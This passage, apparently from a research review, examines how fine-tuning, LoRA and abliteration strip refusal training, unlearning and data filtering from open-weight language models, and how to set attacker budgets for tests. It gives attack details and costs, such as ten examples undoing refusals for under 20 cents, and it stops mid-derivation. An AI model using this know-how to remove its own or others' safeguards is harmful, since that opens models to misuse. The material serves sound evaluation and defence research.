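# Testing tamper-resistant AI safeguards against attackers with large fine-tuning budgets

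## What is a tamper-resistant safeguard, and how does fine-tuning remove it?

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a safety measure that a developer builds into the weights of an AI model so that further training cannot easily remove it. Such safeguards mainly concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. A developer who releases such a model may want it to refuse certain requests or lack certain dangerous knowledge, and to stay that way even when users try to change it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these safeguards in the past several years. But as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues point out in *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have tested them with different attacks and measures, so it is hard to say which ones work.

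### Weights, steps and batches

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the function does. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they train the model on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

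Both phases run the same loop. The training program takes a batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicts them, a quantity known as the loss. It then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves every weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

One such update is a step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and developers usually set it much lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Practical optimisers use refined versions of this formula. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, so the number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. For example, training on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of ten takes 50 steps. The amount of work in a step depends on the batch size. A step with a batch of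 64 covers more than six times as many examples as a step with a batch of ten.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, whereas low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only B and A are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers rather than 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, so an attacker can use cheaper hardware. Hossain and colleagues found that, averaged over 21 models, LoRA was almost exactly as effective as full fine-tuning at removing refusals.

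### Why only the weights count

Companies that keep their models on their own servers add safeguards outside the weights. They screen inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse and ban customers. These safeguards no longer protect a model once its weights are released. A developer can ship a filter with an open model, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also cannot recall the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

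In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which signal that somebody has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Some of these safeguards were removed without fine-tuning. Tampering also includes deleting selected weights and interfering with the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other attack.

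### Three families of safeguard

The standard safeguard is refusal training. The developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually adds reinforcement learning that rewards the answers human raters prefer. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) describes this as the industry's main defence against misuse. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request but isn't designed to change what the model knows.

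Unlearning goes after the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method of this kind called CUT, which trains the model on a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first part of the loss shrinks as the model's activations on hazardous documents move towards a "novice" direction, which the method computes by comparing the activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" prompts. The second part stays small as long as the activations on ordinary text don't change, and α sets the balance between the two. In tests by its developers, CUT also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Circuit breaking and TAR belong to the same family. Circuit breaking also works on the activations, disrupting the internal processes that lead to harmful output, while TAR adds simulated attacks to the training.

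In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents on a subject before the first training run, so that the model never learns it. The Deep Ignorance models of 2025 are the main example. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far favours using filtering to remove knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not to control simple tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse. Developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

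### The early attacks

The clearest early evidence that refusal training is easy to remove comes from tests on models that are long obsolete. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models, Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They trained each on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 330 different harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5.

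Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%, respectively. The ten-example attack cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five training steps on Llama-2 (five epochs with a batch size of ten). The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become more compliant in general and had not just memorised ten bad answers.

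Even ten harmless examples that trained the models to be obedient raised the same measure to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Ordinary fine-tuning had a smaller effect, with one epoch on Alpaca, a common instruction-following dataset with no malicious purpose, raising it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning can also undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps.

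### Why so few steps are enough

Five fine-tuning steps at a low learning rate cannot teach a model much, so if they bring a behaviour back, the model most likely never lost it.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects existing abilities in models small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. Some versions could no longer count *a*s, but in many cases the underlying ability remained. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still read off the number of *a*s, and deleting between five and fifteen neurons restored the skill. They call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a thin, local change that hides an ability without deleting it.

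They repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, which the models had learned to do in pretraining, and then trained the twists back in. They also gave this last round of training to a comparison model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Before that round, one of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%.

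This is a toy version of the difference between hiding knowledge and filtering it out of the training data, and it is encouraging for filtering. It also shows filtering's limit, because by 3,000 steps the comparison model had reached 81% and the head start was gone. The models were tiny, and larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying ability, so the wrapper account is a well-supported guess about what happens in large models.

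Work on refusals in larger chat models suggests the same thing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the output probabilities of safety-trained models with those of their counterparts without safety training, and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. The training had largely taught the model to open with a refusal. If the model gets past that opening, the rest of its reply is much the same as it would have been without the training. Safety training does not seem to have changed much since then. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes that of current models as shallow in this sense, and proposes a scheme that spreads its effect over more of the reply.

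The wrapper account applies less obviously to unlearning, which aims to change the model's internals. Li and colleagues had some reason to think that CUT made deep changes. Linear probes on the treated models did barely better than chance, and an automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge produced only gibberish after 2,500 rounds, whereas it succeeded on the untreated model in under 50. Yet they acknowledge that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models, and a probe's failure to find knowledge is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

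### What the tests measure

Most of the experiments in this field report their results on a few benchmarks, and each has a blind spot.

WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released with CUT, is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. It has about 4,000 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so successful unlearning should lower a model's score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. CUT lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, because Li and colleagues removed anything too sensitive to publish. To check the proxy, they also tested models on 122 of the biology questions they had withheld, and the scores were similar to those on the public questions both before and after unlearning.

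A high WMDP score shows that a model has the knowledge. It does not show that the model could put the pieces together into a working plan. A low score can mislead as well. In their 2024 paper Qi and colleagues tested a model hardened with TAR that scored near 25% in the usual format. When they put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its whole answer, instead of only its first-token preference among A, B, C and D, it got more than 45% right. The knowledge had been there all along. (A corrected version of the model did not show the jump.)

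MMLU measures general ability with four-option questions on academic subjects from law to physics. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard or an attack has badly damaged the model. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, which suggests little general damage. MMLU is still paired with WMDP, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses both to evaluate a new unlearning method. But MMLU can understate damage because the model only has to pick one of four options. The corrected TAR model lost about eleven points on MMLU, from 65.7% to 55.0%, yet it produced nonsense on many inputs. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems that require a written solution, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

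Researchers usually measure refusals with StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024). It puts forbidden requests to a model, and an automated grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Souly and colleagues built it because older tests gave credit for any reply that was not a refusal, even a useless one, and they found that tricks for getting past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. StrongREJECT only partly solves this problem. When Hossain and colleagues let an attack maximise the score with no other constraint, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, appeared very harmful but fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A high score after an attack is also hard to interpret without the score before it, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 with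 no tampering.

More careful tests measure both a model's compliance with harmful requests and its remaining capability. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, five of which carried published defences. They tried 40 training settings for each pairing of attack and model, and counted only the results that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance, after at least one of the attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data still raised the scores, as it had in 2023. The early findings on refusal have therefore held up on newer models and under a stricter test. The benchmark did not cover data filtering.

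### What strength can mean

No safeguard in a model's weights can withstand unlimited training, because an attacker with enough data and compute could overwrite every weight, and the developer's earlier work would then hardly matter. Casper and colleagues accept this for any model, and conclude that a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

The strength of a safeguard therefore depends on how much compute, data, time and skill it takes to remove it and still have a useful model. Burglar-resistant safes are rated in a similar way. As Qi and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, a safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover longer attacks. For language models, nobody has yet settled which tools a test should allow or how long the attack should last.

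## How large a budget should a test grant the attacker, and in what units?

Published tests differ widely in how much training they allow the attacker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten earlier papers in which researchers tried to fine-tune restricted biology knowledge into a language model. The longest attack was 8 steps in one paper and 3,000 in another. *Deep Ignorance* itself used an attack of 10,000 steps. A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning therefore means little until its developers say what sort of attacker they had in mind.

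### The attackers that papers assume

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks. The paper assumes an attacker who can change the weights at will but has limited compute, and gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. It excludes attackers who could use a significant share of the compute needed for pretraining, since they could train a model without safeguards. Within these limits, it tests TAR against up to 26 attacks that vary the learning rate, optimiser, batch size and data. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, while a later version claims resistance for hundreds of steps.

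An attack of 500 steps falls far short of a significant share of pretraining, so the stated threat model also covers much longer attacks. The largest batches in the TAR attacks held 128 examples. If every example had been 2,048 tokens long, 500 steps would have covered 131 million tokens, or 0.024% of the 550 billion tokens on which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their models. An attacker could train for 400 times as long and still use less than 10% of the pretraining budget.

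Other tests have been smaller still. RepNoise, a 2024 defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, was tested against fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Some attackers could spend far more than that would cost. The open-source enthusiasts who strip refusals from chat models could plausibly pool $1 million or more, and a state or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the model's original training cost. It is hard to see what kind of safeguard would stop attackers with budgets like these.

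Part of the disagreement is about whose misuse the safeguard is meant to prevent. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "safety regime", which aims to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and wealth. Qi and colleagues draw a similar line between average-case safety and worst-case security. They add that most stakeholders care mainly about worst-case security, because a single determined attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

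The accidental and security regimes need different tests, and the accidental one doesn't necessarily need the smaller budget. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may train it for longer than many attackers would, but on harmless text and with ordinary settings. A test of accidental misuse should copy those conditions. In the security regime, the attacker chooses the data and settings to break the safeguard, so the tester has to look for the worst case.

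"Motivated attackers" also covers everyone from a curious student to an intelligence agency, so no single budget can represent them all. Information security deals with this range by sorting attackers into levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five levels of protection for a developer's research secrets, each matched to a level of adversary capacity. It adapts these levels from an earlier framework for protecting model weights from theft. The top level of capacity in that framework is roughly a thousand experts working for years on one operation with up to $1 billion.

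Tampering tests have no agreed tiers of this kind. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers still measure attacks in different units, such as tokens, steps, compute and effort. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's own open model, is at the generous end. It assumed a technically expert attacker with a seven-figure compute budget.

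### The cheapest alternative sets a ceiling

None of these threat models includes an attacker who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, work that came out of Apple, write the limit as a condition on the attacker's budget:

C_attack ≪ min(C_pretrain, C_distill)

Here C_pretrain is the cost of pretraining an equivalent model, C_distill is the cost of distilling one (training a new model to reproduce the released model's outputs), and ≪ means "far below". According to Sakamoto and colleagues, the two costs are of the same order, and no defence can withstand an attacker whose budget covers them.

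Distillation gets round only some safeguards. Sakamoto and colleagues want to make a model expensive to fine-tune, but an attacker could avoid that expense by distilling the model into a copy with an ordinary design. Distilling a model whose training data was filtered to exclude virology would not help, because the copy would not know any virology either. The attacker would have to distil a different model that has the knowledge.

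Often there is a cheaper option than either, which is to use another model that already has the ability and lacks the safeguard. What the attacker has to pay is therefore the smallest of four amounts:

min(remove the safeguard, pretrain a model, distil a model, use an unguarded one)

Raising the first amount above the others gains nothing.

For small research models the ceiling is very low. O'Brien and colleagues needed 15,632 H100-hours to pretrain one of theirs (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $4 per H100-hour, at which the whole run would cost about $63,000.

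An attacker wouldn't have to pay even that, because better models are free to download. The Deep Ignorance model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4%. This doesn't undermine the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who built their models to study a method. But a test of how well a method resists tampering doesn't necessarily measure how much protection a particular release would give the public.

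The ceiling also depends on what other developers do. If every comparable open model had a safeguard that cost $50,000 to remove, an attacker would have to spend that much, unless a developer released an equally capable model without a safeguard, which the attacker could use instead. The protection a developer gets from adding a strong safeguard therefore depends partly on competitors doing the same.

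No safeguard in the weights can stop an attacker who can afford to train a model from scratch, but raising the cost of removal towards the cost of that training would still stop everybody poorer. It might also help against rich attackers if governments became able to trace very large training runs, because somebody pretraining a frontier model would be much easier to notice than somebody fine-tuning one for an afternoon. The monitoring would have to work across borders, and it wouldn't help at all for small models.

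### Ratings with stated limits

A sensible claim about a safeguard could follow the TL-15 rating for safes, which specifies the attacker, the tools and the time limit. Qi and colleagues want developers to limit their claims in the same way and then test everything those claims cover.

For a language model, a rating might be that an experienced engineer used up to 1,000 GPU-hours on full fine-tuning and LoRA, tried up to 40 settings on a named dataset, and could not raise the model's score on the restricted task more than five points above chance while keeping its general ability within 10% of its original level. These numbers are illustrative. A buyer, regulator or rival researcher could check such a claim and see that it doesn't cover an attack that uses 10,000 GPU-hours.

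The comparison with safes makes language models look more secure than they are, though. A safe only has to hold until somebody notices the burglar, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded the weights. An attacker who unlocks a model can also give copies to everyone else, while a burglar has to open each safe separately. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, which compares the cost of single attacks, doesn't account for this copying.

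*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the developer commits to a defence before release, while the attacker decides how long to train after looking at the released weights. The paper borrows a rule from research on fooling image classifiers: few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Testers in that field should therefore plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations and confirm that doubling the number doesn't change it.

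O'Brien and colleagues accept much the same point about their own result. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run a few thousand more, at very little extra cost. So a safeguard that survives 100 steps but fails at 1,000 barely hinders such an attacker.

A test should produce a curve of results against attack budget rather than a single pass or fail. Zloczower and colleagues trained for 3,375 steps and saved the model at 21 points, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each point they measured both harmfulness and general ability, and they ran the same attack on an undefended model. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the safeguard slowed the attack or whether it would have been slow anyway.

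Even such a curve can understate what an attacker could achieve with a small budget. In these runs the learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, which suits a long run. An attacker who planned to stop after 100 steps would have raised it sooner and probably got further.

### One attack in several units

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* is a convenient example because the published figures are unusually complete. The models have 6.9 billion weights. The attack made two passes over a collection of scientific papers on restricted subjects, 305 million tokens in all, in batches of 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

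A common rule of thumb turns tokens into computation. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. About two of the six go on the model's prediction and about four on working out the gradient. For the attack, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

and for pretraining on 550 billion tokens it gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. The attack therefore needed about 0.055% of the computation that pretraining did.

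The next step is from computation to money:

cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × rental price

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOPs per second. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34% utilisation and a price of $4 an hour, so the attack takes between 10 and 11 hours and costs about $42.

Measured running times give nearly the same figure. The four fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer version of the H100 with more memory. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of full fine-tuning takes close to 10 H200-hours, or $50 at $5 per H200-hour.

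| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 10,000 | about 131,000 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| FLOPs (6ND) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.055% |
| GPU-hours | about 10 (H200) | 15,632 (H100) | about 0.06% |
| Dollars | about $50 | about $63,000 | about 0.08% |

Measuring in steps makes the attack look much larger than the other units do. The attack took almost 8% as many steps as pretraining, but each attack step covered at most 33,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the 4.2 million in a pretraining step.

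The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. In the list that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, a 2024 attack by Łucki and colleagues ran for 3,000 steps with one example per batch, or 3,000 examples in total. The TAR attacks ran for at most 500 steps, but with batches of up to 128, so they may have used up to 64,000 examples, over twenty times more than the Łucki attack.

Counting examples fixes this but leaves out how long the examples are and how often they repeat. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 150 million distinct tokens, each seen twice. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples three times each, and say they tested the effect of longer training, not of more varied data.

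Tokens are a better unit, but each token takes more compute in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in which each token took 4.1 times as many FLOPs at 3 billion weights as at 650 million, so they report recovery in FLOPs.

FLOPs allow comparisons between models of different sizes if everyone counts them the same way. O'Brien and colleagues found that their pretraining took about 8.32ND operations (3.14 × 10²² FLOPs) rather than the rule-of-thumb 6ND, mainly because their software recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. Dividing the rule-of-thumb figure for the attack by the measured figure for pretraining gives 0.04%, whereas using the rule of thumb for both gives 0.055%.

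FLOPs also don't measure memory, which at least one defence depends on. Sakamoto and colleagues replace parts of a network with much deeper and narrower parts that do nearly the same job with about as many weights. Running the model requires little extra memory because the program can discard each intermediate result as it goes, but training requires much more because the program must keep those results to compute the gradient. Each chip can then handle fewer training examples at once.

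A defence might force an attacker to rent chips for much longer without increasing the number of steps or tokens the attack needs. A test that set the budget in steps would miss this effect. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore measure cost in GPU-hours, which the attacker pays for. Their defence also makes harmless fine-tuning more expensive.

The GPU-hours an attack takes depend on the chip and on how well the attacker uses it, and its dollar cost depends on current prices. Measuring the attack as a share of pretraining avoids both problems, but the share depends on how long the developer pretrained the model. If O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained their model on 5.5 trillion tokens instead of 550 billion, the same $50 attack would have been 0.0055% of pretraining instead of 0.055%, and it would have looked ten times weaker.

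Some attacks measure close to zero in all of these units. Abliteration, for example, finds a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing and removes it without gradient training, so a safeguard that withstands 100,000 steps of fine-tuning could still fail against it. Its budget is the number of configurations the attacker tries. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that 20 randomly chosen configurations achieved on average 64% of the full attack's success rate on models with one billion weights and 66% on models with eight billion, so the number of tries did not have to grow with the model.

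### Counting the search

The $50 pays for one run with settings that O'Brien and colleagues had already chosen. An attacker who has to find good settings must pay for the failures as well. Sakamoto and colleagues include them in their definition of cost, which is the minimum over all the strategies A that bring the locked model g up to performance p on a task T:

C_T(g → p) = min C(A), subject to perf_T(A(g)) ≥ p

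A strategy here has to be one a real attacker could carry out. If it involves a search over learning rates or batch sizes, every trial adds to C(A). Trying 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each pairing of attack and model, would raise the cost from $50 to $2,000 if every trial ran to full length, though an attacker could stop the bad ones early.

No experiment can directly measure the minimum budget needed to break a safeguard, because nobody can try every strategy. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the budget it used, while a failed attack shows only that that attack wasn't enough. Further research can therefore lower an estimate of the minimum much more easily than raise it.

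Sakamoto and colleagues express the strength of a defence as a ratio κ, the cost of adapting the locked model divided by the cost of adapting the original. Ratios are useful for comparing methods, but a large ratio can still mean a low absolute cost. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 cost less than 20 cents, so a defence with κ = 100 would have raised the cost to less than $20.

### What a million dollars would buy

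One run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs $50, so $1 million would buy 20,000 runs. It would also pay for fully pretraining the kind of model it targets 16 times. A million-dollar budget is therefore well above the ceiling for a model of this size, and it makes no sense to ask whether a safeguard could stop an attacker with that much money.

For a model with $100 million of pretraining compute, an attack that still took 0.055% of pretraining would cost about $55,000, a serious sum for a student but a trivial one for a government. The $1 million budget of a well-funded group of enthusiasts would buy 18 attempts. It would also equal 1% of the pretraining cost, the bottom of the range suggested above for states. The $55,000 figure is only a scaled-up guess, because whether the attack's share of pretraining stays constant as models grow is an empirical question.

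Breaking the safeguard may cost more than $50. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant up to 305 million tokens, the longest attack they ran, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figure as roughly enough to undo the filtering. If the models did resist an attack of that length, the true cost is higher than $50 by an unknown amount.

The most defensible test budget is tied to the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. If that alternative is pretraining, the attack should run up to a few per cent of the pretraining compute. The test should also report results at smaller budgets and give each budget in dollars as well as a share of pretraining compute. This is affordable for research models. One per cent of pretraining for a *Deep Ignorance* model is about 156 H100-hours, or $625, and ten per cent is about $6,250. For a model that cost $100 million to pretrain,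 one per cent is $1 million, which few outside the developer could pay.

### What money buys less easily

An attacker with a budget of 1% of pretraining would also run short of data. For a *Deep Ignorance* model, that budget would be 5.5 billion tokens, or about 36 passes over the papers used in the attack. Repeating the same text that often may teach the model little new. At some point, a larger compute budget stops helping unless the attacker also has more data.

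O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms, but argue that good data may become the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, which is 4,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning run. They suggest that a comparable training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous text might be much harder to obtain than a fairly harmless proxy.

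The $200,000 figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it covers expert-written questions as well as documents, and the documents are scientific papers from the public database PubMed. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* itself says that nobody understands well how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

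The right budget and units probably differ from one safeguard to another. An attacker needs little data to remove refusals, since ten harmless examples were enough in 2023. Data can be an obstacle to teaching a model knowledge it lacks, depending on the field. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates for protein models, on the grounds that most of the relevant sequences are already public.

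If a lack of data limits attackers, developers and researchers have some control over how much they can get. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but kept back the documents they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their weights nor the withheld sequences, and suggest that controls on access to data may have to supplement filtering. A test should therefore specify what data the attacker had and where it came from. Giving the attacker an expert-made dataset is a reasonable worst case, but it leaves out what may be the most expensive part of the attack, which is getting the data.

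A longer attack needs more compute but hardly any more skill, so requiring more steps does little to raise the skill required. People who can't fine-tune a language model at all can't begin the attack, and Maiwald and colleagues allow that this may currently apply to some dangerous actors. Defences that make training unstable might demand more skill, since the attacker has to judge what has gone wrong.

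One skilled person can also remove a safeguard on behalf of many unskilled ones. This clearly happens with refusals, given the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. It may happen less with specialised hazardous knowledge, because far fewer people want it and those who have it would have reasons not to say so. A test of refusals should probably assume an expert attacker, whatever the skill of the eventual user. The case for also testing less skilled attackers is stronger for hazardous knowledge.

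Attackers also need a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and tests usually give them one. Researchers who restore a model's knowledge of biology can score it on WMDP after each run and keep the best version. An attacker without expertise would see confident answers and might not know which were right. That is a real handicap when choosing among 20,000 runs, though a smaller one when the safeguard is refusal, because anyone can see whether a model has complied.

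Test scores can mislead even when there is an answer key. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options from the WMDP biology set without the questions, all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. An attack might raise the score by making the model better at spotting patterns in the answer options, and both the tester and the attacker could mistake this for recovered knowledge.

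### Barriers that lose value over time

A developer can't strengthen a safeguard once the weights are public, while the price of computation tends to fall as chips improve. Suppose, for illustration, that it halved every two years. The $55,000 attack would then cost less than $14,000 after four years and about $1,700 after ten, so a safeguard that kept out hobbyists at release would no longer do so.

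It is useful to report the attack's cost as a share of pretraining cost, because cheaper chips would lower both by the same factor and leave the share at 0.055%. But more efficient ways to fine-tune would lower the share too, and the dollar cost determines who can afford the attack. Anyone who states a barrier in dollars should give the date and the assumed price per GPU-hour, so that others can later work out how much the barrier has shrunk.

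## How long do safeguards added after pretraining last?

Developers add most safeguards against tampering to a finished model shortly before release. These safeguards cost far less than pretraining the model again, and a developer can apply them to any model it already has. Estimates of how long they last depend heavily on who runs the attack. The inventors of these methods have reported resistance to hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas other researchers have usually undone the same methods in between twenty and a few hundred steps.

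### Making harmful training expensive

Much of this work goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a released model to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while it stayed useful for other things. Their yardstick is a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing:

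saving at p = C(random weights, p) − C(released weights, p)

Here C is the computation an attacker needs to reach performance p on the harmful task. An ordinary pretrained model saves the attacker a lot of computation, while an ideal self-destructing model saves none, so its pretraining is worthless to the attacker. The paper defines a similar measure for data, which compares how well the two networks perform after training on the same small number of examples.

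Their experiment tested only the effect of limiting the attacker's data. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender from a professional biography with the pronouns neutralised, and the harmless task was to identify the person's profession. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attacker's fine-tuning while the defender is still training the model. After 50,000 steps of MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, they gave the attacker 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings. However many examples the attacker had, it did about as badly as it would have starting from random weights. The defence had no apparent effect without simulated attack steps, so the simulation matters. But because the attacker was short of data rather than compute, the result is little evidence of how the defence would fare against long attacks on large models.

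Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, stated the goal more precisely. Let f(t) be the harmfulness of the model after t steps of attack, and φ the most harmfulness the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that

f(t) ≤ φ for every t

so that no number of steps is enough. Weak resistance means only that

f(t) ≤ φ for every t up to t_max

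and the defender tries to push t_max beyond what the attacker can afford. For strong resistance they suggest cryptographic schemes in which nobody can modify the weights without authorisation. Anyone can modify the weights of an ordinary open model, so the methods in this section offer weak resistance at best, and the question is how large t_max is.

They also list things a defence should not break, including the model's ability to learn harmless tasks. They treat this ability as optional, but point out that without it, ordinary users would have an innocent reason to remove the defence. They recommend testing a defence over a wide range of learning rates, from one too low to teach the model anything to one high enough to ruin it. Many later papers would have reached different conclusions if they had tested this way.

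### How TAR works

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, applies MLAC's approach to language models with billions of weights. It begins with an ordinary safeguard, which for hazardous knowledge is a form of unlearning. This unlearning assigns a fixed random vector to each token and pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those vectors, while training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this safeguard alone reduced the score on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance. But it was no harder to remove than other unlearning methods, and fine-tuning attacks raised the score to 61.6% on average.

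The next stage, a loop within a loop, adds the tamper resistance. In the inner loop, the training program attacks the current weights with 64 steps of fine-tuning, usually on hazardous text. At intervals, it measures how well the defence is working, using text that the attack has not trained on. In the outer loop, it uses those measurements to adjust the weights from before the attack, so that the same attack would do worse next time. Then it discards the attacked weights and starts again. The program makes 750 of these outer updates, so the defender runs about 48,000 steps of simulated attack in total.

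An exact outer update would have to account for how a small change in the starting weights θ alters all 64 steps that follow, which is impractical for a model of this size. TAR uses a first-order approximation instead. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is the total distance and direction that the attack moves them. The chain rule gives

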